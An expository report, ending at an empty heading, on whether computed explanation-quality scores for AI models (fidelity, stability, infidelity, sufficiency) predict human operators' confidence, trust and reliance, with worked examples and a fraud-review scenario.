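# Testing explanation quality scores against operators' confidence and trust

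## The question and the ideas it needs

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. It exists because many models now in use, especially deep neural networks, have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow a prediction through by hand. Researchers have also developed many methods for grading explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use computed measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. To compute such a measure, a program takes the model and the explanation and, without human participants, returns a number for, say, how accurately the explanation reflects the model. Far fewer researchers have tested whether these numbers predict anything about the people who later use the explanations.

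In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) built a screen that resembles a fraud department's tools. An analyst opens a card payment and sees a risk score between 0 and 1 and a bar chart of the four features that moved the score most. The analyst marks the payment as risk or no risk, then rates their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The researchers also computed several scores for the charts without involving analysts. One measures how fast the model becomes uncertain as a program removes features in the chart's order of importance. Another measures how far the bars move when the details of the payment change slightly.

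Even if a chart does well on both, the analyst who sees it may not be surer of the decision, think the model more competent, or follow the model when they should. The same is true of any operator, meaning a person who sees an AI system's output while making decisions or supervising.

### What an explanation can get wrong about a model

The bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count attributions among the most common explanations of trained models. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. For images, the numbers usually appear as a heat map. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. For each feature, it compares the model's output with and without that feature and takes a weighted average of the difference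 over all combinations of the other features. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline output. If the baseline risk is 0.10 and a payment scores 0.82, the contributions sum to 0.72, and a bar of 0.40 for the payment amount means the amount accounts for more than half of the difference.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so "absent" needs a definition. The program can insert a fixed reference value, a value from a randomly chosen payment, or one from payments similar to the case at hand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight such versions, which can produce different charts for the same payment and model. Random values can also create payments that could never occur, and the chart then partly describes how the model behaves on those impossible payments. The chart also leaves out most features, showing only four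 of the 54 in the study's fraud data.

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For example, the model would have passed the payment if the amount had been €240 instead of €900. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running the altered payment through it. But other small changes might also have changed the output, and which one the analyst sees depends on how the search program measures the size of a change and which changes it treats as realistic.

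Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave a general reason to expect errors in explanations of black boxes, which she defines as models that are either too complicated for a human to comprehend or proprietary. Such an explanation usually comes from a second, simpler procedure. If that procedure matched the black box everywhere, people could discard the black box and keep the explanation. Since they keep both, the explanation must differ from the model somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user generally does not know which cases those are.

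An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate how the model produced them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such models typically use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she describes. A simple rule based on race could therefore reproduce many of the model's predictions. A judge given that rule as an explanation would read that the model predicts arrest because the person is black, although the model never used race.

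Her remedy is to abandon black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build models that people can read directly. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also prefer such models where feasible, but note that many modern models, including language models, have no known readable equivalent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that every explanation is an approximation. They consider it unproductive to keep proving that some method is not perfectly faithful, and want graded criteria that let a researcher call an explanation faithful enough for a given use. Applying such criteria requires finding out how much fidelity a given user needs.

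### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Many authors call this faithfulness or correctness. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly treat it as an objective relation between explanation and model that does not depend on any reader. Some authors use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how often a stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original. The race rule could do well by the narrow definition and still fail the broad one. Throughout this report, fidelity has the broad meaning.

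Nobody can work out how a large neural network reasons by inspecting its parts, so fidelity scores rely on proxies. Typically, a program alters the inputs that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of fidelity. Anyone who wants a faithful explanation must therefore first choose among competing measures of fidelity, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from this problem.

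Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the explainer again. Two payments that differ by a few cents and receive the same risk score should get nearly the same chart. Stumpf and colleagues class stability as partly subjective because someone has to decide which payments and which charts count as similar. Stability does not guarantee fidelity, since a program that printed the same four bars for every payment would be perfectly stable but carry no information about the model. If the model reacts sharply to a small change in the input, a faithful explanation has to change with it and will therefore be less stable.

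Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was correct and whether the explanation was faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system whose explanations can be plausible without being faithful. The system processes a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer, but its designer has rigged the highlights to fall on random content words when the answer is right and on random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers find the highlighted words fairly convincing and the highlighted punctuation absurd, so they tend to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, and they do better at the task than they did without the highlights. Yet the highlights never reflected how the system reached its answer. Improved performance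 by users therefore cannot prove fidelity.

Asking users whether an explanation is faithful does not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with heat maps for a photograph that a model has labelled as a bird. If the map highlights an unexpected area, the fault may lie in the model or in the map. A map that highlights the expected area is also ambiguous, because a faulty explainer can make a flawed model look sensible. In a clinic, this second case is more worrying, since a doctor could accept a diagnosis based on medical evidence that the model did not use.

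### Confidence, trust and reliance

On the human side, too, several different things go by similar names. One fraud analyst's week is enough to separate them.

A model gives a payment a risk score of 0.91. The analyst sees that the customer phoned ahead about the purchase, so she marks it as no risk. Her decision confidence (how sure she is of her own decision) is high, but her confidence in the AI (how sure she is that the model's output on this payment is right) is low. A study that asks only "how confident are you?" may measure either one, depending on how participants interpret the question.

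Trust usually covers more than a single payment. Over several months the analyst has compared the model's alerts with the frauds the bank later confirmed, and concluded that it is good at spotting stolen cards. This is cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement that the system is competent, reliable and understandable. She has also worked with the tool since her first week and would be sorry to lose it, even for a better one. That attachment is affective trust. The fidelity of a bar chart could reasonably affect her judgement of the tool's competence, but it is hard to see why it would affect her attachment.

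Reliance is whether the analyst follows the model's advice or overrides it. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish it from trust because reliance is behaviour that a researcher can observe, and because it can occur without trust. For example, late on Friday, with forty payments in the queue, the analyst might rely on a second model by accepting every flag it raises, even though she doesn't trust it.

Whether the analyst's trust is deserved is a separate question. Her trust is calibrated if it is higher in the cases where the system is more often right. If the first model rarely errs on stolen cards but often errs on travel bookings, a well-calibrated analyst accepts its flags on the cards and checks the bookings herself. An explanation that raised her trust equally on both would make her calibration worse.

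Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. For example, an analyst sees a score of 0.88 and a plausible chart, and confirms a fraud without opening the account history, which would have shown that the customer makes the same payment every month. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues audit for automation bias by checking whether explanations raise confidence while accuracy stays the same. This pattern is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show automation bias, because an analyst can feel surer of her decisions without following the model more often.

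### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, and their names for these levels are still used.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, fraud analysts review payments with and without the chart, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task. A good result at this level is strong evidence because the study tests the system on the task it was built for.

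Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can stand in for scarce experts. Participants might pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They might also say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Lay participants are easier to find and cheaper to recruit, and the researcher can control conditions such as time pressure. Actual studies do not always fit a single level of evaluation. The fraud-review experiment had 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, and some of the cases came from public datasets on credit and maternal health.

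Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. It uses a formal definition, such as a fidelity score or a count of the features shown, as a proxy for explanation quality.

This last level dominates machine-learning research. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed list of questions about 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. A hand check of only 25 answers found 88% agreement. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database more broadly and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm that 128 of these, or 0.7%, had tested a method with people. They identified human testing by searching titles and abstracts for particular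 phrases, so they missed studies described in other words or mentioned only in the body of a paper. The true share is probably higher, though Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring it only to 7%. Neither figure represents research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 35.3% had used quantitative metrics on a recent project and 11.8% had run a user study. The most common method, used by 44.1%, was comparing explanations with expert knowledge. By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, this comparison tests plausibility, because the expert knows the domain but not the model.

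This is largely because experiments with people take time and money and need ethical approval, which Doshi-Velez and Kim think may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's means. A formula also turns explanation quality into something a program can optimise. A better reason is that if people cannot judge fidelity, it has to be checked without them. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking it before any user study, so that researchers don't waste participants' time on technically unsound explanations.

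Problems arise when a researcher treats a higher score as a benefit to users. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally grounded evaluation, the third level, most appropriate once human experiments had validated the kind of model or explanation in question. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. In their example, researchers who show that their explanations are sparser than a rival's assume that experiments at the other two levels have already shown sparsity to be desirable.

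For fidelity, that earlier work is mostly missing. Baer and colleagues describe two links between an explanation and its promised benefit. The explanation must reflect the model accurately, and that accuracy must then lead to human understanding. They describe the second link as largely untested, although a large literature measures the first. They suggest the second link could fail because users may not notice a difference in fidelity, or because the difference may be in a part of the explanation that they ignore. People may also learn well enough from an imperfect explanation until its errors pass some threshold. In any of these cases, a small gain in the score would change little for the user.

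*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) likewise found little evidence on how measurable properties of explanations relate to whether the explanations are appropriate in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim had imagined collecting such evidence in a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each cell recording how well people did the task with that method. Researchers could then look for the factors that predict success. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that the table would be expensive, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

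## How fidelity and stability are computed

A model small enough to check by hand can illustrate most of the scores. Let the output be f = 3a + 2b + c, with a, b and c all equal to 1, so that f = 6. A feature counts as absent when its value is 0. Removing a lowers the output by 3, removing b by 2 and removing c by 1, so the attribution (3, 2, 1) is exactly right. The attribution (1, 2, 3) ranks the features in the wrong order and should receive a lower fidelity score.

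### Removing features in order of importance

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores for heat maps, deletion and insertion. For deletion, a program blanks out the pixels of an image step by step, starting with those the heat map marks as most important. After each step, it records the probability the model gives to its original answer. It plots this probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve. If the heat map correctly marks the pixels that drive the output, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small.

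On the small model, a program that follows (3, 2, 1) removes a, then b, then c, and the output falls from 6 to 3, 1 and 0. Divided by 6, these values are 1, 0.50, 0.17 and 0. Each removal takes up a third of the horizontal axis, so the area is

(1/3) × [(1 + 0)/2 + 0.50 + 0.17] ≈ 0.39

A program that follows (1, 2, 3) removes c first. The output goes from 6 to 5, 3 and 0, and the area is about 0.61. Lower is better, so the right attribution gets the better score. No attribution can get below 0.39 on this case, because even the best order needs three steps to bring the output down to 0.

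For insertion, the program starts from an empty image and adds pixels in order of importance, and a larger area is better. Here the insertion areas are 0.61 for (3, 2, 1) and 0.39 for (1, 2, 3), each equal to one minus the deletion area. This always happens when the model adds up separate contributions and both scores use the same baseline. In an image classifier, where pixels matter in combination, different maps can score best on deletion and insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion, and uses this to explain why its own method leads on deletion while RISE leads on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. This argument is reasonable, but deletion is also the score on which the paper's own method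 leads.

Both areas depend only on the order of the features. An attribution of (300, 2, 1) would get the same 0.39 as the exact attribution, although a bar chart of it would give an analyst a very different idea of the model.

Two related scores make a single cut instead of drawing a curve. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives them in this form, where R is the set of features that the explanation singles out:

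comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R), higher is better

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R), lower is better

If R is the top two features, the attribution (3, 2, 1) puts a and b in R, so comprehensiveness is 6 − 1 = 5 and sufficiency is 6 − 5 = 1. The reversed attribution puts b and c in R, and both scores are 3. These scores suit the four-bar chart in the fraud study because R can be exactly the features the analyst sees.

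### Checking the sizes of the numbers

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined, brings in the sizes of the attributions. The program picks many sets S of features, all of the same size. For each set it adds up the attributions, sets those features to the baseline, and records how far the output drops. The score is the correlation between the two:

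faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of φᵢ over S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. With sets of one feature, the drops in the small model are 3, 2 and 1, so (3, 2, 1) scores +1 and (1, 2, 3) scores −1. But (30, 20, 10) also scores +1, and so does (13, 12, 11), a chart with three almost equal bars. A correlation ignores the scale of the numbers and any constant added to all of them. With dozens of features a program can try only a sample of the possible sets, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate for that reason.

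Infidelity is stricter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change, and measure the squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses, and I·φ is the change in output that the attribution implies. If I removes one of the three features at random, (3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0 and (1, 2, 3) has (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7. The two attributions that had a perfect correlation score far worse, with infidelities of 100 for (13, 12, 11) and 378 for (30, 20, 10). But infidelity has no upper limit and depends on the units of the output. A bank that expressed its risk scores and attributions as percentages instead of fractions would multiply every infidelity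 by 10,000.

### What takes the place of a removed feature

Changing the value that stands for "absent" can reverse which attribution scores better. Suppose the researcher uses the average case instead of zero, and the averages are 0.9 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.5 for c. Since a is already close to its average, replacing it lowers the output by only 0.3. Replacing b lowers it by 1.6 and replacing c by 0.5. If the program measures deletion from the original output down to the average case's output, (3, 2, 1) gets an area of 0.53 and (1, 2, 3) gets 0.47, so the attribution that was exactly wrong now scores better.

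Either baseline is acceptable. A zero baseline is used to measure what the features contribute compared with nothing, and an average baseline to measure what sets this case apart from a typical one. Bhatt and colleagues list several conventions, including an input for which the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, and a baseline that another model has learned to generate.

The setting sometimes helps with the choice of baseline. US lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement* examines how to check such notices for fidelity. The official interpretation of the rule requires no particular method but gives two examples, both of which imply a baseline other than zero. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just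 passed.

Altering an image can also make it look like something else. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Yeh and colleagues prove that each choice of perturbation has its own best explanation. If the changes are tiny steps along one feature at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient, the slope of the output for each feature. If the program sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution is the drop in output from removing each feature. A particular weighting of feature combinations makes Shapley values optimal, so a researcher who uses that weighting to compare SHAP with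 other methods has largely decided the result in SHAP's favor.

### Comparing with a surrogate or a known answer

Some explanations are themselves small models. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that a researcher trains to imitate a complex one. The usual score is the share of cases on which the two agree:

agreement = (number of cases where surrogate and model give the same output) / (number of cases)

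*Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) calls this external fidelity and contrasts it with internal fidelity, which concerns how the model reaches its output. Rudin's race rule is an example of how the two can differ.

*Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposes a looser measure, the difference in performance between the black box and the transparent model offered as its explanation. If a cancer detector is 99.5% accurate and the transparent model is 95.5% accurate, the difference is 4 percentage points. Two models with equal accuracy are not necessarily equivalent, though Rosenfeld treats a difference of zero as a sign that they are. For example, if two yes-or-no classifiers each get five of the same 100 cases wrong, but not the same five, they can disagree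 on as many as ten.

The most direct test uses a model whose workings are fully known. Velmurugan and colleagues train a decision tree, which reaches each output through a series of yes-or-no questions, and take the features on a case's path as the true ones. In their example, a tree classes a patient as diabetic because her glucose is under 127.5 and she has had more than five pregnancies, so the true features are glucose and pregnancies. They then compute

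recall = (true features that the explanation names) / (all true features)

precision = (true features that the explanation names) / (all features that the explanation names)

An explanation that named glucose, age and body mass would have a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/3. The researcher must decide how many features count as "named". Velmurugan and colleagues use a long list for recall and only the features with the highest weights for precision. They also average ten explanations of each case to smooth out random variation. The average represents the explanation method more fairly, but an operator normally sees a single run, which may be worse than the average.

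They acknowledge that an explainer's success on a simple tree does not show that it will be faithful to a neural network. They also scored LIME and SHAP on black boxes, and found that fidelity depended so much on the model, the explainer and the data that they could not call either method superior.

### Stability

Yeh and colleagues give two formulas for stability. In both, x′ is any input within a small distance r of the original x, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance:

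maximum sensitivity = largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

local Lipschitz score = largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Lower scores are better for both fidelity and stability. The program can't try every neighbour, so it draws a random sample and keeps the worst result. Bhatt and colleagues also define an average version, which is less sensitive to a single bad neighbour.

Suppose a rises from 1 to 1.1 in the small model. Its contribution rises to 3.3, so the exact attribution moves from (3, 2, 1) to (3.3, 2, 1), a distance of 0.3. The input moved by 0.1, so the ratio is 3, and no other neighbour would give a higher one. If an explainer instead returns (2.4, 2.6, 1) for the new input, its attribution has moved by about 0.85 and the ratio is 8.5. Its top two features have also swapped places, even though a became more important. An analyst who saw the two charts in succession would have good reason to question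 the tool.

A ratio of zero is not ideal, however, because an explainer that kept returning (3, 2, 1) would be slightly wrong at a = 1.1. At a = 2, where the exact attribution is (6, 2, 1), it would understate the contribution of a by half. Because a constant explanation gets the best possible sensitivity score, Yeh and colleagues use sensitivity together with infidelity. They show that moderate smoothing, which means averaging the explainer's attributions over nearby inputs, can improve both.

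How much an explanation should change between inputs also depends on what its numbers mean. If they are slopes instead of contributions, the correct explanation of the small model is (3, 2, 1) for every input, so the explanation should not change at all. A researcher who compares the stability of a gradient method with that of SHAP is therefore partly comparing slopes with contributions.

One way to allow for justified movement is to divide by the change in the output:

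output-relative stability = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / |f(x′) − f(x)|

When a rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.3. The exact attribution then scores 1 and the erratic one about 2.8. The formula divides by zero when the output does not change, so a program has to add a small constant to the denominator. Bhatt and colleagues instead compare a case only with neighbours that have the same output, on the principle that explanations should vary in proportion to changes in what they explain. Even then, an explanation should not always stay constant. If a rises to 1.1 while b falls to 0.85, the output of the small model stays at 6, but the exact attribution becomes (3.3, 1.7, 1). A faithful explanation has to reflect this change in how the inputs contribute to the output.

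Another kind of instability arises with no change to the input. LIME explains a case by generating random variations of it, running the model on them, and fitting a simple surrogate to the results. As Velmurugan and colleagues explain, the number of possible variations grows with the number of features while LIME draws only a limited sample, so each run may rest on different variations and give a different explanation. To measure this, a researcher can run the explainer several times on one case and average the overlap between each pair of runs:

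overlap = (features in both charts) / (features in either chart)

Two four-bar charts that share three features, of five in total, have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) similarly describe stability as the degree to which one prediction can receive different and possibly conflicting explanations. There is no natural level at which a score becomes acceptable. In their experiments on benchmark data, they labelled the least stable 10% and the least faithful 10% of explanations as low quality.

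In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) computed stability for models that classify malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. They added random noise to each case ten times, rescaled every explanation so that its numbers summed to 1, and measured how far the proportions shifted. A score of 1 means no shift. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. Part of this difference probably comes from LIME's sampling, as they suggest, because LIME was run again on each noisy copy. The score therefore reflects both sensitivity to the input and variation between runs.

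SHAP had the highest stability in the study, 0.978, when applied to an XGBoost model. In some cases it gave every feature an importance of zero, and the researchers had to add a tiny constant to each number before they could compute the score. An operator would have seen an empty chart in those cases, which hardly changes from one input to the next.

### When fidelity scores disagree

*Navigating Disagreement* proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation of the same output as best. The proof uses a constructed model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three attributions, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness consider only the top two features of each.

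| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first attribution matches the single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But it is the worst of the three on sufficiency, because the model needs features 1 and 2 in combination with others and outputs only 1 out of 20 when given those two alone. It is also the worst on comprehensiveness, since removing features 1 and 2 together leaves an output of 6, while removing 3 and 4 leaves only 1. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output.

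The paper concludes that the scores measure different quantities, rather than one quantity with noise. An attribution can be read as a claim about how much the output would change if a feature changed, that the output depends on the listed features, or that those features are enough to support the output. Each score tests one of these claims. The paper argues that the explanation's use has to determine which claim it makes, because requiring it to be accurate does not settle this.

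Choosing a fidelity measure for the fraud chart can be hard because analysts may well read the chart differently. An analyst who compares the lengths of the bars needs low infidelity. One who thinks "without that amount, this payment would have passed" needs high comprehensiveness. One who looks at the four bars and skips the rest of the record relies on sufficiency.

### Testing the scores against a known truth

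If a model's true explanation is known, a researcher can check both the explainers and the scores used to rate them. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. They read each explanation directly off the tree, so its fidelity was perfect by construction, and computed four scores on 2,000 images. They then repeated the experiment with a new tree and images with textured backgrounds instead of black ones.

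| Score | Value they count as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (a correlation over one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (average drop as regions are removed) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. They say results were worse on textured images because perturbing those images produces pictures unlike any in the training data, since a black patch that would be invisible on a black background stands out on a textured one.

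Some of the shortfall may not come from flaws in the scores. The tree shows which pixels it used, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get. The researchers assigned weights with a formula based on how well each question in the tree separates the training data, and infidelity penalises any error in those weights. A score of 1 is also not always attainable. In the small model, the exact attribution leaves a deletion area of 0.39, so the area above the curve is 0.61, and no attribution can do better. Features in decision trees also interact, which adds a further difficulty. If a tree outputs yes only when two conditions both hold, removing either one changes the output and removing both changes it no further, so no two numbers assigned to the conditions can add up correctly for all three removals.

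The spread of the results is harder to dismiss. On the black images, infidelity ranged from 0 to 481, even though all the explanations were read off the same tree in the same way. The two correlation scores nearly matched on black backgrounds but diverged on textured ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recount earlier checks that also found problems with fidelity scores. Tomsett and colleagues put region perturbation and the faithfulness estimate through three sanity checks in 2020 and judged both unreliable. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues tested ten fidelity scores against their own conditions, and none fully met them.

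### Very confident models

A score can also fail by giving every explanation nearly the same value. If a model's probability is 0.999 and removing the top features identified by either of two explanations leaves it above 0.99, their deletion scores will hardly differ. Such extreme confidence is common in overfitted models, which have memorised their training data. The choice of output scale matters here, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible as a probability but cuts the odds about tenfold, from 999:1 to 99:1.

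Ralinirina and colleagues report a case of this kind. Their data had 253 records and 83 features, and they audited 30 test cases. They replaced the most important 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features with their averages and computed

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

For XGBoost, SHAP scored 0.620 at every step, and LIME scored between 0.620 and 0.622. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and advise checking for it before auditing explanations.

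Their evidence for that diagnosis is thin. The random forest and the neural network separated the classes just as well on the test data, yet their fidelity curves were not flat. The curve for a less flexible version of XGBoost, which they trained to reduce overfitting, stayed almost flat at 0.71 to 0.72. More favourably, if replacing three features changes the output as much as replacing 82, those three may be the only ones that matter, and both explainers may have found them. Removing three features at random would help to show which explanation is right.

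More seriously, a fidelity score near 1 means, by the formula, that removing the top features barely changed the prediction, but Ralinirina and colleagues describe it as a sign of a noticeable shift. On the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by less than 2%. This gave a score of 0.984, which they take as proof that the features are important. The paper's overall "Trust Score" averages stability with fidelity as computed by the printed formula, so it is higher for explanations whose top features make little difference. Its calculation also includes no measurement of anyone's trust.

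### What disagreement means for a correlation with human responses

If two fidelity scores rank a pair of charts in opposite orders and analysts are more confident with one of the charts, only one of the scores can have predicted that difference. Across many charts, if two scores are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with confidence can't add up to more than 1. For example, if one score's correlation with confidence is 0.8, the other's can be at most 0.6. If the two scores consistently rank explanations in opposite orders, one can rise with confidence only where the other falls.

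A finding that "fidelity predicts confidence" holds only for the score, baseline and perturbation that produced it, and a null result for deletion area doesn't show whether infidelity predicts confidence. If a score barely varies between explanations, as may happen with a very confident model, a weak correlation is uninformative because the operators never saw explanations that differed much on that score.

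## How operators' confidence and trust are measured

The simplest way to measure operators' confidence is to ask them for one rating after each decision, as in the fraud study, where the options were weak, moderate or strong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Eight of them collected confidence ratings, which were the most common self-report measure.

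Psychologists are wary of measuring anything with a single question. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) explain in *Perceived System Predictability* that asking several questions lets a researcher check whether the answers correlate, and so whether they reflect one underlying thing. Being unable to check this matters less for decision confidence, because the researcher usually knows which decisions were right and can compare the ratings with that.

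### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments and states the probability that each of her decisions is right. The researcher groups the decisions by stated confidence and calculates each group's accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points underconfident |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points overconfident |
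| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points overconfident |

A calibration curve plots accuracy against stated confidence. If the analyst were perfectly calibrated, it would follow the diagonal, with 60% of the 60% decisions correct and so on. Hers rises, so her confidence carries some information, but accuracy climbs only 10 points while stated confidence climbs 35. The average gap, weighted by the number of decisions, is

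calibration error = (40 × 5 + 40 × 10 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 10 points

A chart that raised every rating by 5 points without changing any decision would increase this error to 11, but a study that recorded only average confidence would show an improvement.

Besides calibration error, a researcher needs to check whether confidence is higher on correct decisions than on incorrect ones. Her overall accuracy is 69%, so if she answered "69%" every time, her calibration error would be zero, but her ratings would not help anyone choose which payments to check again. Both checks need a lot of data. With 20 decisions in the top group, chance alone could easily have produced 13 or 17 correct answers instead of 15.

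The three labels in the fraud study allow only part of this analysis. A researcher can check whether "strong" decisions are right more often than "weak" ones, but not whether operators who choose "strong" are overconfident, because the label doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire in human-AI interaction research is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, so many researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements and average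 all twelve.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trust questionnaire's items can be combined into one score. Each of 1,485 US residents watched two videos, one of an AI system working well and one of a system failing. The failures were obvious. A chatbot claimed that the sky is brown, and an automated car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A model with a single dimension of trust fitted the answers poorly, with a misfit (RMSEA) of 0.157, when researchers usually want less than 0.06. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, at 0.103, but still missed that standard. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate averages for the positive and negative items.

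Trust and distrust may appear as two dimensions partly because of wording, since every distrust item is negative and every trust item is positive. Someone who tends to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. However, positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust but only at −0.17 with distrust, which is some evidence of a real difference. Researchers can follow the recommendation without settling this, because reporting both averages loses no information.

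The questionnaire clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. Whether the AI in the video worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores. But the difference between a working chatbot and one that gets the colour of the sky wrong is far larger than the difference between charts with infidelities of 2 and 3. The participants also watched other people's interactions and made no decisions themselves.

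Some of Jian's items fit explanation studies badly. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, point out that nobody has explained what "integrity" means for a machine, and that the researcher already knows how familiar each participant is with the system. They recommend their own trust scale, mostly adapted from older questionnaires, and call it reliable because its items resemble ones that other researchers had tested. That resemblance is a reason to expect reliability, but the adapted scale still needs its own test. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, and note that researchers rarely check the new version.

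### Cognitive and affective items

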